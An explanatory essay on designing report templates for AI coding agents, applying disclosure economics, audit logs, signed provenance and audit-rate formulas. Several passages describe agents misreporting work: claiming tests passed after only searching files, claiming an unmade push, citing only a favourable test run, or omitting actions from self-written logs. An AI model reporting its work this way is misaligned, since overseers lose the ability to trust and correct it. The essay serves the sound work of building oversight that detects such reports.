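# When a Required Report Field Carries Information: Verifiable and Unverifiable Answers in Mandated Templates

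## What a required report field is meant to do, and when theory says it works

A report template is a form with fixed questions that somebody has to answer before others act on their work or buy what they sell. Governments have relied on such forms for over a century. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, begin their history of government-mandated disclosure in the United States with the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act. They go on to the 1934 law under which public companies file quarterly and yearly accounts, and the 1986 law that produced the Toxics Release Inventory. Each required question on a template, together with its answer, is a field. The person, firm or machine that fills in the template is the reporter, and whoever reads the result and decides on it is the reviewer. (Economists say sender and receiver.)

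A required field reliably makes omissions visible. A reporter with nothing to put down leaves a blank or writes "not checked", whereas free prose would show no gap. Since the early 1980s, economists have had a fairly precise account of when the answer itself tells the reviewer something. It does if the reporter can prove it, or if a false answer can be caught or is burdensome to give. Otherwise, it is informative only to the extent that the reporter and reviewer want similar things.

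### A handover report with six fields

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit code and run commands with little supervision. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a date-handling bug in a billing program. When the agent finishes, it leaves a note: "I corrected the date handling and the tests pass."

That note can mislead the developer even if everything in it is true. The agent may have edited two more files after running the tests, so the passing result applies to an older version of the code. Or the tests may not cover the last day of a month, when the fault first appeared. To notice such omissions, a reader needs to know what the note should include, and few do. Even readers who know that something may be missing tend to be too generous about it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many players in a laboratory game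 were not sceptical enough about what the other side withheld.

Shaofei Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives an example from finance. A new hedge fund trades on internal capital for a while before it opens to outside investors, who do not see when that trial period began. The manager can drop the early weeks from the record and show only the later, better ones, even though every return reported is genuine. A coding agent does much the same when it runs its tests nine times and reports only the ninth run.

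The template for the handover puts the missing questions on the page:

| Field | An answer the agent might give |
|---|---|
| Tests run and their results | 214 run, 214 passed |
| Version tested | the identifier of the exact state of the code on which the tests ran |
| Files changed | three file names |
| Conditions not tested | dates in other time zones |
| Known problems | none |
| Confidence that the task is done | high |

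The second line lets the developer compare the tested version with the delivered one. The fourth requires the agent either to name the month-end gap or to leave it out of the one place where the developer will look for it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, saw a use for compulsory disclosure in such cases. A disclosure law seems to help when the buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the countless possible defects of a house. If only a few specific facts matter, he argued, the buyer can simply ask for them.

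Fixing the questions in advance also stops the reporter from choosing which facts to report. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has N pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only k of them. He found an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing alone) in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. Suppose the agent has scores from ten test suites, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best three will average about 82, while three that the developer named beforehand will average 50, the same as all ten. The buyer in Milgrom's model allows for the selection and infers that the unreported items are no better than the worst one reported, but someone skimming a handover note may not make that inference. Set questions also make reports comparable, which Dranove and Jin count among the distinguishing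 features of disclosure.

### Why reporters with proof show it

None of this shows that the answers are worth reading. The relevant theory began with a different question, whether anyone needs to require disclosure at all.

Narrow the first field to a single number, test coverage, which is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Suppose coverage is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, each equally likely as far as the reviewer knows. The agent can prove the true figure at no cost by attaching a log that it had no means of altering. For the moment no field requires it to. It may attach the log or leave it out, and it does better the higher the reviewer's estimate. (The argument needs no view on what an AI agent wants. It is enough that training or instructions have left the agent acting in whatever way gets its work accepted.)

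Start with every reporter silent and follow the reviewer's estimate:

| Coverage of those still silent | Reviewer's estimate for a silent reporter | Who gains by showing the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | nobody |

A reporter at 50 has no reason to disclose in the first row, since reviewers already read silence as 50. Silence becomes worse than disclosure for the reporters in the middle only after the better ones have disclosed, and then for the ones below them. Economists call this chain of inferences unraveling. The rows need not take any time, because a reviewer who can follow the reasoning reads silence as zero from the start.

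Grossman illustrates this with a box that holds up to 100 apples. A seller who declares "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who puts no label on the box must have none.

Milgrom's proof reaches the same conclusion without the rounds. Any reporter can prove the true figure, so no reporter will accept an estimate below it. The reviewer's estimates, averaged over all the reporters, must also equal the true average of 50, or the reviewer would be making a systematic mistake. Since no estimate is below the true figure and the averages match, every estimate must equal the true figure.

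On this account, a required field is unnecessary. Grossman himself concluded that the government has no reason to encourage disclosure when it costs nothing. But he urged "extreme caution" about this policy conclusion, because the theorem fails once disclosure is costly.

### What the argument assumes

Now suppose that assembling the proof is as bad for the reporter as losing 30 points on the reviewer's estimate. The reporter at 100 is left with 70 and still discloses. The reporter at 75 also discloses, because that leaves 45, while staying silent would bring an estimate of 37.5. The reporter at 50 would be left with only 20 after disclosing, but gets 25 by staying silent along with the reporters at 0 and 25. Disclosure therefore stops at 75. Three of the five reporters show nothing, and the reviewer cannot tell 50 from 0. Dranove and Jin report the general result, which goes back to work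 by Grossman and Hart and by Jovanovic, that only sellers above some threshold disclose. They see this pattern in hospitals, where highly ranked ones often advertise their rankings and average ones do not.

Here a requirement brings in evidence that the reporters in the middle would otherwise withhold, but it is less clear whether that evidence is worth the cost of disclosing it. Jovanovic showed that when cost is the only reason for silence, mandatory disclosure leads to more disclosure than is socially optimal.

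The reviewer must also know that the reporter has the evidence. An agent that never measured coverage has no log to attach, and an agent with an embarrassing log can pretend that it never measured coverage either. Shaofei Jiang reviews several models in which unraveling fails for this reason. The reviewer also has to treat silence as the worst news consistent with it, and the players Jin and colleagues observed often didn't.

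The theory also depends on reporters' motives. In the classical models, every reporter gains by moving the reviewer's belief in the same direction, so in any group of silent reporters, someone would rather disclose. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows why this condition matters. If a buyer proves to a monopolist exactly what a good is worth to her, the monopolist charges her exactly that. She gains nothing by full disclosure, and the possible equilibria range from complete revelation to complete silence. A coverage field seems to meet the condition, because a reporter at 75 gains by being distinguished from one at 50. A field for spare working hours might not, if the reviewer responds to a candid figure by assigning more work.

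Milgrom pointed out that his own version made a strong assumption. In effect, the buyer could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so could always detect that the salesman was holding something back. A required field gives a reviewer part of that ability, because an empty coverage line shows that something is missing. It helps much less with incomplete answers. An agent that has encountered four faults can list only one under "known problems", and the line will look as complete as an honest one.

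Mandatory disclosure can reduce how much evidence reporters gather. Dranove and Jin cite papers by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell on reporters who have to pay for information. If these reporters must disclose whatever they find, they may look less hard. A drug company, for example, might limit its studies of side effects. Similarly, an agent that must list every failing test has some reason to run fewer tests. This is one argument for putting "conditions not tested" on the form beside the results, so that readers can see what the agent didn't check.

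### When the reporter can type any number

All of the reasoning so far also assumes that reporters cannot lie. Grossman made this explicit with the example of a one-ounce diamond, whose seller may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, which is vague but true, but may not claim that it weighs two. He defended the restriction by arguing that where checking costs nothing, sellers would guarantee their claims, and buyers would treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Milgrom's salesman may conceal data but may not misreport them, and Milgrom suggested that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law might stop him from doing so.

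We now drop that assumption. The template requires the agent to fill in the coverage field, but the form accepts any number with no log attached. If the reviewer believed what she read, a reporter at 0 would get an estimate of 0 by typing 0 and an estimate of 100 by typing 100. Reporters at 25, 50 and 75 would also get a higher estimate by typing 100, so all five types report 100. The reviewer therefore learns nothing about coverage from the report, and her best estimate is the average over all reporters, which is 50, the same as before the agent wrote anything.

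She cannot solve this by interpreting the numbers differently. If two answers led her to different estimates, every reporter would give the answer that led to the higher one, whatever the truth. So all the answers that reporters actually give must lead her to the same estimate, which can only be 50.

Typed figures harm the reviewer and can also get good work rejected. Suppose the developer accepts a change only if she expects coverage of at least 60. With provable figures, she accepts the changes at 75 and 100 and sends back the rest. With typed figures, she expects 50 from everybody and sends everything back, including the two in five she would have wanted. If she requires only 40, typed figures lead her to accept everything, including the change with no tests. A developer who takes the typed 100 at face value overestimates coverage by 50 points on average, and would have been safer without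 the field.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements like these, which require nothing from the sender and which nobody can check. The formal study of cheap talk goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases. If both sides rank the possible decisions the same way, the sender reveals everything in at least one equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, no equilibrium leaves either side better off than "babbling", in which the messages carry no information.

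Cheap talk can therefore still carry information. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that talk will generally bring about efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible, each of which they say economists sometimes hold. In the coverage example, the developer can't believe the estimate because the reporter wants a high one whatever the facts are. An agent that acted in line with her interest in working code could honestly report 25, and she could believe it.

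### The question to put to each field

Two coverage fields can have identical wording, yet one may work and the other fail, depending on what would happen to a reporter who lied. Anyone who designs a template, or relies on a completed one, faces that same question for every line.

For Grossman's diamond seller, the buyer has the stone weighed and returns it. For the agent typing 100 into an unchecked box, nothing happens. Xu Jiang, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, puts the two cases on one scale, as an infinite cost of lying and a cost of zero, and then works through the ground between them. A manager knows the true value of a firm, v, and reports r = v + b, where b is the exaggeration. Exaggerating costs the manager ½cb², so a little padding is nearly free and a lot of it is expensive; the constant c sets how fast the cost climbs. Investors expect some padding,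 b̂, and subtract it. The manager therefore chooses b to maximise

v + b − b̂ − ½cb².

The manager's best choice is b = 1/c, whatever the value of v. Investors can work this out too, so they subtract the exaggeration of 1/c and recover the true value. Similarly, if every coding agent overstated its coverage by ten points, a reviewer who knew this would read 60 as 50 and lose no information.

That result is a little too optimistic. Percentages stop at 100, so with ten points of padding a true 90 and a true 100 are both reported as 100. A more serious problem is that the reviewer has to know how badly the reporter wants to impress her. The slides next cover a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors do not know this about the manager. They can then correct for padding only on average, and they move their valuation by less than one point for each point in the report. They give the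 report more weight when misreporting would hurt the manager more, and less when the manager's motives are harder to guess. Still, the lesson for a template is fairly encouraging. True answers can carry information even when false ones are possible, as long as a false answer would hurt the reporter somewhat and the reviewer has a rough idea of who would give one anyway.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often reporters give an answer when it is true than when it is false. When everybody types 100, the ratio is 1 and the answer is what Milgrom calls neutral news, a signal that doesn't change the reader's beliefs. If fear of a check stops half of the reporters whose coverage is below 100 from typing 100, while those at 100 still type it, the ratio rises to 2. A reviewer who reads "100" can then raise her probability that coverage is 100 from one in five to one in three.

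This question is easy to answer for some fields in the handover report. If an agent leaves a file out of "files changed", the developer can find the omission in seconds by checking the version-control system, which keeps the history of the code. If the agent enters "high" under confidence, the developer has no record to check it against, and even a failure of the billing program the next morning wouldn't contradict it. The entry resembles Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify, mainly because nobody can say what "best" means. Whether "version tested" can be verified depends on how the test run is recorded. If the testing system stamps every result with the version it ran on, anyone who looks can spot a wrong entry. But if the agent's own sentence is the only record of the test run, the agent can enter any identifier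 it likes.

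## Finding the record that could contradict each answer

As with "version tested", the value of every other line in the handover report depends on what else recorded the work. A designer can class the fields of any template by asking four things about each:

1. Which record would show a false answer to be false?
2. Who writes that record, and who could change it?
3. Can the reviewer get it?
4. What rule turns the record into a verdict?

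An independent record is one that the reporter neither writes nor can alter. For the answer "214 run, 214 passed", the record to look for is the output of the test runner, the program that executes the tests and counts the failures. If a separate testing service ran the tests, the agent had no hand in that output. But if the agent ran them in its own terminal and typed the output into the report, it wrote both the answer and the record, and comparing the two would show only whether it had copied its own figures correctly.

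If the agent works in a temporary environment, the log may disappear with that environment before the developer opens the report. She also needs to decide what would make an answer false before she reads the log. For example, she needs to decide whether "214 passed" is false if the runner skipped three further tests, or if the agent edited a file after the run. Once the log is open and the deadline is close, it is tempting to settle such questions in whichever way lets the work through.

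A field is verifiable if a false answer would conflict with a record the reviewer can obtain, whether or not she checks it every time. Sometimes she can make the record herself. For example, the developer can run the 214 tests on the delivered code. This would show whether they pass now, but not whether the agent ever ran them. Knowing whether they pass now may be all she needs to decide whether to accept the code.

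### The answers that the facts leave open

Economists describe this with a set M(θ), the answers a reporter can give when the true facts are θ. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied reporters whose available answers depend on the truth in this way. In the coverage example, a reporter at 75 who must attach an independent log can report only 75, so M(75) = {75}. If the form accepts any typed number, M(75) and M(0) are both {0, 25, 50, 75, 100}, and the answer is cheap talk.

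Many fields fall between these extremes. Suppose a testing service issues a signed certificate for each part of the program that the tests reach. The agent can withhold certificates but cannot forge them. If the tests reach 75 percent of the program, the agent can report 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent, but not 100. Three of these answers are false, but the developer still learns the truth because an agent aiming for a high estimate will hand in every certificate.

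Suppose the service issues certificates for failing tests instead. An agent with four failures can hand in any number from none to four. It wants the number to look low, so it hands in none, and so does every other agent. The agent is equally free to withhold certificates in both cases, and the only change is whether it wants the number to look high or low. A designer should therefore ask whether the facts rule out the false answers a reporter would like to give, since ruling out other false answers does no good.

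Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, illustrate this kind of evidence with a rare coin that a man may or may not have found on an archaeological expedition. He can prove he has the coin by showing it, but he can't prove he doesn't have it, because nobody can search every place where he might have hidden it. His failure to show the coin is fairly good evidence that he didn't find it if he would be rewarded for it, but very weak evidence if he would have to surrender it.

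Limited exaggeration is another intermediate case. Suppose the developer repeats enough of the tests to notice an overstatement of 50 points but not one of 25. A reporter can then type the true figure or the next one up without being caught. As before, the developer wants to accept changes with coverage of 75 or 100. If she accepts a typed 75, reporters at 50 will type 75 and be accepted. She can prevent this by accepting only a typed 100, which reporters at 75 can type but those at 50 can't. She then makes the right decision every time, but only because the reporters at 75 lie, since one who honestly typed 75 would be rejected.

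Green and Laffont worked out when a reviewer can avoid this and get the same decisions from truthful answers. In Bull and Watson's restatement of the condition, a reporter who can pass for another must also be able to give every answer open to that other reporter. The certificates for coverage meet this condition because a reporter at 75 can pass for one at 50 and can show anything that the one at 50 could show. The padded figures don't meet it because a reporter at 50 can pass for one at 75 but cannot claim 100, which the one at 75 can do.

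The number of attachments a form allows also matters. Suppose some agents have a log of passing month-end tests, some have a log of passing time-zone tests, and some have both, but the form has room for only one attachment. An agent with both logs must choose one, and its submission then looks the same as one from an agent that has only that log. Bull and Watson use an example with this structure to show that a piece of evidence need not have a fixed meaning. The problem disappears if every reporter can make one submission that proves as much as all its possible submissions combined. Reporters can always do this if they are free to submit everything they have, which is a good reason to let a field take any number of attachments.

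Where that isn't possible, the order of steps can help. In another of their examples, one player must name the true state, and an opponent may present only one of two documents. When both documents exist, the opponent can refute either of two false claims, but he has to hear the claim before choosing which document to present. If both players move at once, no rule achieves the same result. For a template, this suggests letting whoever checks a field read the answer before deciding which record to pull.

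### Turning a statement into something that records can settle

The sets show which false answers are available, but a designer still has to decide what an answer claims. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give a procedure for this. They define a claim about an AI agent as auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the agent was supposed to follow, and which version of it;
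- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, obtainable from named writers;
- the rule for deciding.

The definition is adapted from ISAE 3000, an international standard for accountants. Before accepting certain kinds of work, an accountant asks whether there are suitable criteria to judge by and whether the evidence will be obtainable. The answer "Our agent is safe" fails the definition, whatever the logs contain, because it gives no criteria for judging safety.

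An auditable claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. The definition therefore guarantees only that people will know in advance what would settle the claim.

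Their worked example concerns a firm whose AI agent summarises documents and sends them by email. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without specifying a period, policy or record. The rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026. Each email must satisfy version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact file beforehand. This claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

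Three systems keep the relevant records. The agent writes its own log. An authorization server, which issues permissions, records each approval as a grant. A mail gateway, through which every external email has to pass, records deliveries and computes a hash of each attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Zhao and colleagues then vary the evidence that reaches the auditor:

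| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on recipient and file, and the server recorded a person's approval | This email complied; the claim still needs the others |
| C | The gateway delivered an email that a user had confirmed in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant for it | Claim contradicted |
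| D | The agent's entry for an email lacks a grant number, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | This email undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, and the gateway's log lists four | Fourth email undecidable |

State A resembles a template answer such as "our process requires all tests to pass before delivery". The settings can show what the agent was able to do, but they don't record what it did in March.

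State C depends on which system recorded the approval. The agent's own interface recorded that someone using a particular user's account clicked to confirm, but P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server, and there was none. If the form had included a field reading "approved by a person: yes", the agent could have filled it in from that click. The verdict doesn't show that the user didn't intend to send the email, and even a proper grant wouldn't show that the user understood what was in the file.

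Reporting a violation in State D would be a mistake, because the grant is missing from the surviving records but may have existed in the lost hour. The auditor reports the lost log as a record-keeping failure and leaves open whether the email was a violation.

The fourth email in State E looks damning, but other people might have used the same account. The gateway recorded the account but not the program that sent the email, so even an independent record can lack the detail that matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest having the gateway also record which client program sent each message.

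All these records are invented for teaching. No agent ran, and nobody has tested the method. Zhao and colleagues propose a test in which testers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields or whole logs, and count how often people using the procedure reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that is right. Until then, the case shows that the procedure is coherent but offers little evidence that busy reviewers would apply it well.

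### Why the reporter's own log cannot show that nothing is missing

A short proof underlies the example. It assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records, and that it may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

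Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, a and b, both with valid grants. In one history, those were the only emails. In another, the agent also sent c without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

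The argument applies to any log, however long and detailed, because the same log could also come from a history with one more unrecorded violation. So no sound rule that relies only on the audited party's records can support a claim that every action complied, or that nothing is missing from those records.

The assumption that the agent never invents entries makes the result stronger, since omission alone is enough to make the log fail as a check. But designers shouldn't make the same assumption about their own templates, because an agent that writes its own test log might well be able to enter 214 passes that never happened.

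The proof also sets a very high standard, because a sound rule can never be wrong, whereas most reviewers would settle for being right nearly all the time. If writing a long, consistent and false log takes effort, or if this agent's earlier logs have held up when checked, a complete-looking log may reasonably raise the developer's confidence (its likelihood ratio, in the terms used earlier, can be above 1). The strength of that evidence depends on the reporter's honesty or the difficulty of faking the log, so it is not an independent check. Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), which professional auditors have to consider.

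### "I ran the test" and "I found nothing else"

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. In State C, one email delivered without a grant was enough to contradict the claim, even if other records from that month were missing. The server's log of grants did have to be complete, because the violation was the absence of a grant. If the policy had simply forbidden emails to a certain address, a single delivery record would have been enough.

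Answers in a template differ in the same way. "I ran the month-end test" claims that one event happened, so one entry in an independent log can support it. "I found nothing else" covers everything the agent might have found. A single entry can contradict it, such as an error message that appeared on the agent's terminal and is missing from the report. To support it, the developer would need a complete record of what the agent came across. Even a full log of the agent's commands wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show whether the agent noticed a fault while reading the code.

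A version-control comparison can support the equally sweeping claim "I changed no other files", because it lists every difference whether or not the agent logged its edits. It covers only files under version control, so it would miss a changed server setting. Within that limit it is complete, and a designer who wants to ask for a negative answer should look for a record that is similarly complete within known limits.

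Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, matched claims in coding agents' final messages with logs of the agents' actions, which were written by the software around each agent and not by the agent itself. Of 20,641 claims from real development sessions, about 63% concerned actions, 32% concerned outcomes, and 5% concerned something the agent had not done. Each type of claim needs a different record. The command that posted a review comment is enough to confirm "posted a review comment". To check "all tests pass", the log has to contain the action that established the result. To confirm "I did not modify the settings file", the log has to be complete and have no entry that touches that file.

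Agents sometimes reported a result without taking the step that would have produced it. One reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only text searches through the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but its log ended with a command that only displays the state of the local copy. The logs don't prove that the tests would have failed, but a rule requiring a matching log entry would catch both reports.

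A matching entry is not always enough. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, notes that a completed entry in a log of effects does not show that the workspace reached the intended state. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence to match a claim's object, conditions and state, because a test run that passed on yesterday's code cannot support a claim about today's.

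Another language model could do this matching, but it may accept claims too readily. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one for claims that simple text matching could not place, then had 99 of those claims coded by hand. The model judged that the log supported 66 of them, while the hand coding found support for 36. In 37 cases the model accepted a claim that the hand coding rejected, and the reverse happened only seven times. The sample was deliberately spread over the different verdicts, so these figures don't measure how often agents make unsupported claims. They do suggest that asking a model whether the log supports a claim is too loose a rule. A stricter rule would require, for example, an entry in which the test runner started and finished.

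### Attaching the record to the answer

Reviewers are more likely to use a record that comes with the report than one they have to hunt for. The simplest way to attach one is to cite the output of a command. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes a coding agent that cites terminal logs and test outputs so that the user can trace the steps it took. The cited output is an independent record of the command only if the surrounding software captured it and the agent can't retype or edit it, since text the agent can change is just a longer version of its answer.

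Even a genuine citation shows only what the agent chose to cite. The agent that reports only the ninth of its nine test runs can cite that run accurately. To learn about the other eight, the developer needs either the whole log, or a field that asks for the number of runs and a log to check that number against.

Software builders have worked out a more formal arrangement. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts and pronounced "salsa", is an industry specification for showing where a piece of software came from. Its central document is provenance, a record of how a package was built, which includes the source code, the build platform and the settings. The specification grades provenance by completeness (what information it contains), authenticity (how firmly one can tie it to the builder) and accuracy (how hard it is to tamper with while the build is running). The levels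 are described in SLSA's *Build* overview, and the main specification gives the detailed requirements:

| Level | Where the provenance comes from | What forging it takes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No requirement | Not applicable | No requirement |
| 1 | The build process; a signature is optional | "Trivial to bypass or forge" | Best effort |
| 2 | A hosted build platform, which signs it | A deliberate attack, possibly an easy one | Should be complete, but may miss some settings supplied from outside |
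| 3 | A hardened platform that keeps the signing key away from the user's build steps | Exploiting a weakness that most attackers could not | Lists all settings supplied from outside; other software used in the build is still best effort |

The third column is in effect a scale of how hard or risky it is to give a false answer. Level 1 catches honest mistakes. Level 2 also deters people who have something to lose, and SLSA mentions employees who might be fired. That threat may do little to deter an AI agent, so there is more reason for a template for agents to require level 3, where whoever runs the build cannot access the key that signs the record.

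SLSA covers builds, but a testing service could handle the "version tested" field in the same way. The service would fetch the code itself, run the tests, and sign a statement linking the result to the exact version. The agent could request a run but couldn't write the statement. The warning in the last column applies here, because two runs on the same version of the billing program might use different versions of its date-arithmetic library, and one might pass while the other fails. Unless the statement also lists the library versions, "version tested" identifies only part of what was tested.

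Somebody also has to compare a signed statement with something else. Under SLSA, the verifier, a person or program, first checks that the signature belongs to a trusted platform and that the package's fingerprint matches the one in the provenance. It then compares the source and settings with expected values. The specification recommends rejecting unfamiliar settings, which answers the fourth question from the beginning in advance. It also favors explicit statements about a particular package over inferences from the platform's configuration, because configurations are hard to get right and keep right. State A in the email example failed for a related reason.

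A gateway log is useful when the answer concerns effects on the outside world. The gateway is a component that the agent does not control, and it keeps its own record of each action that passes through it. For a coding agent, it could be the server that receives finished code, whose log would have contradicted the claim about pushed changes. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the two logs in both directions. An entry found only in the agent's log may describe something that never happened, while one found only in the gateway's log suggests that the agent omitted something. Neither comparison helps with an action that bypassed the gateway. Gateways may also collect a lot of private information, so Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the details that the rule requires, and limiting who can see them and for how long.

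All of these arrangements move trust somewhere else. SLSA's level 3 gives no protection if somebody compromises the build platform, and no level deals with a producer who deliberately makes malicious software or with bad code that was built honestly. A developer who relies on a testing service has to trust it, but she can examine one service carefully and then rely on it for thousands of reports, which is much less work than judging the honesty of each one.

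### A valid signature on an incomplete log

A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed a log and that nobody has changed it since. This property is called integrity. The signature does not show that the log is complete, meaning that it contains everything that happened, though suppliers often present signed logs as if it did.

The agent that ran its tests nine times might also write the log. Many such logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody later deletes the entry for the fifth run, the fingerprint in the sixth entry no longer matches the entry before it, so a reader can detect the deletion.

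If the agent holds the signing key and nobody else has a copy of the chain, it can still write a new chain without the fifth run and sign that, and the new log will pass every check. To prevent this, the developer can require the agent to send the latest fingerprint to another party after each entry. A rewritten chain will not match that checkpoint. But the agent could also run the tests eight times without recording them and begin the log at the ninth run. The log would then have one entry, carry a valid signature and match the checkpoint, despite omitting the first eight runs.

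The proof about the two histories applies here unchanged. An action that never entered the log alters neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint, so the history that includes it and the history that doesn't both pass verification. In State E, the agent's chained and signed log passed verification, and the auditor learned of the fourth email only because the gateway had recorded it. *Hearsay* (2026) likewise concluded that an outsider cannot check the record of an agent's run if one piece of software wrote all of it, but can if there is a second writer.

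Signatures are still worth having because, without one, a reporter could alter an independent log on its way to the reviewer. A designer might sensibly require a signature on whatever record the testing service or gateway produces. A signature on the agent's own account adds much less. It stops the agent from later denying what it reported, which can matter once there is a penalty for false answers, but it gives no reason to think the account is complete.

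### The six fields of the handover report

The developer can now classify each line of her template. Assume that she has the original code and that a separate testing service runs the tests and logs every run. She can read that log without asking the agent. She can also get the log of the agent's commands, which the surrounding software writes.

"Conditions not tested" and "known problems" are partly verifiable, because a record may contradict the answer but cannot show that it is complete. If the agent leaves the month-end case out of the untested conditions, the developer can search the tests for a date at the end of a month and find that there isn't one. She can only check the conditions she thinks of, because there is no finite list to check the answer against. Similarly, any unreported error in the agent's command log contradicts "Known problems: none", but no log could establish that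 the agent knew of no other problems.

| Field | Record that could contradict the answer | Who writes it | Rule for "contradicted" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run and their results | Log of test runs | Testing service | No finished run matches the reported counts | Verifiable; unverifiable if the agent writes the only log, unless the developer reruns the tests |
| Version tested | Version stamp on the test result | Testing service | The stamp differs from the reported version | Verifiable; unverifiable without the stamp |
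| Files changed | Comparison of the code before and after | The developer, using version control | The comparison shows a file that the agent did not list, or lacks one that it did | Verifiable, for files under version control |
| Conditions not tested | The tests themselves and the log of runs | The developer searches the tests; the testing service writes the log | A condition that the developer names is neither tested nor listed | Partly verifiable |
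| Known problems | Log of commands and their output | The software around the agent | The log contains an unresolved error that the agent did not list | Partly verifiable |
| Confidence that the task is done | None for a single report | Nobody | None | Unverifiable |

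## Setting the audit rate and the penalty for a false answer

A log can't deter false answers if no one ever reads it. The testing service records every run, but the developer has other work and won't check the log for every report. She has to decide how often to check and how to penalize a reporter whose answer turns out to be false.

Take a field that asks about month-end dates and accepts two answers, "checked" and "not checked". Suppose the agent did not check them. If it admits this, the developer sends the work back, and we count that outcome as 0 for the reporter. A false "checked" brings the reporter G if she accepts it. If she audits the answer, meaning that she compares it with the log, she discovers the lie and the reporter loses F. She audits each "checked" with probability q, the audit rate. On average, the lie brings

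(1 − q)G − qF.

Lying doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which is the case when

q ≥ G/(G + F).

With G = 1 and F = 4, the developer has to audit one answer in five. If F is 0, she has to audit every answer, because a reporter who loses nothing when caught has a reason to lie whenever an answer might go unaudited.

A large penalty can only partly replace frequent audits, because a reporter can't lose more than it has and logs are sometimes wrong. Under the formula, auditing one answer in a hundred would be enough with F = 99, but a single missing log entry could then ruin a reporter who told the truth.

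Lowering G also helps. G and F are both measured relative to the payoff from an honest answer, so they depend on how the developer treats "not checked". Suppose she stops sending such work back and accepts it provisionally, which is worth half as much to the reporter as full acceptance. The reporter now gains only 0.5 from a successful lie and loses 4.5 from a lie she catches, because being caught also forfeits the provisional acceptance. The required audit rate falls from 20% to 10%.

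Audits can miss false answers. For a partly verifiable field such as "known problems", the command log might expose only half of them, and the developer would then have to audit 40% of reports to get the same deterrence. If audits exposed only one false answer in ten, lying would still be worthwhile at F = 4 even if she audited every report.

Who bears the loss also matters. A human contractor caught lying may lose the client. An AI agent that stops running when the task ends has no wages or future contracts to lose. Its supplier might still lose a customer, and training could give the agent a tendency to avoid false reports. Where neither applies, F is close to 0 and only checking every answer is enough. This is practical for some fields, such as the "files changed" line, which a script can compare with the version-control history on every submission.

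### What a "checked" answer is worth

The developer wants to know how far to believe a "checked" in front of her. Let π be the share of reporters who really did check, and assume that all of them say so. Let λ be the probability that a reporter who did not check claims it anyway. True reporters then give the answer every time and the others give it with probability λ, so the likelihood ratio is 1/λ. The probability that a "checked" answer is true is

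π/(π + (1 − π)λ).

If 60 of every 100 agents really check, this gives:

| Share of non-checkers who claim to have checked (λ) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that "checked" is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 75% |
| 1/6 | 6 | 90% |
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% |

The share of agents that really check matters as much as the likelihood ratio. If only one agent in ten does, an answer with a likelihood ratio of 6 has a 40% chance of being true, so the developer should still treat it as more likely false than true.

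Reporters differ in G. One who faces a release deadline gains a lot from a quick acceptance, while another could easily do the check tomorrow. If every reporter had the same G and F, λ would drop from 1 to 0 as the audit rate passed the threshold, and auditing 19% of answers would be wasted effort. Suppose instead that F is 4 for all reporters and G is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Auditing 20% of answers then deters those with G below 1, which is half of them, and the developer needs a rate of one in three to deter them all. A rate too low to stop every lie can therefore still stop some, and the developer has a reason to audit more when she knows that the reporter is under pressure.

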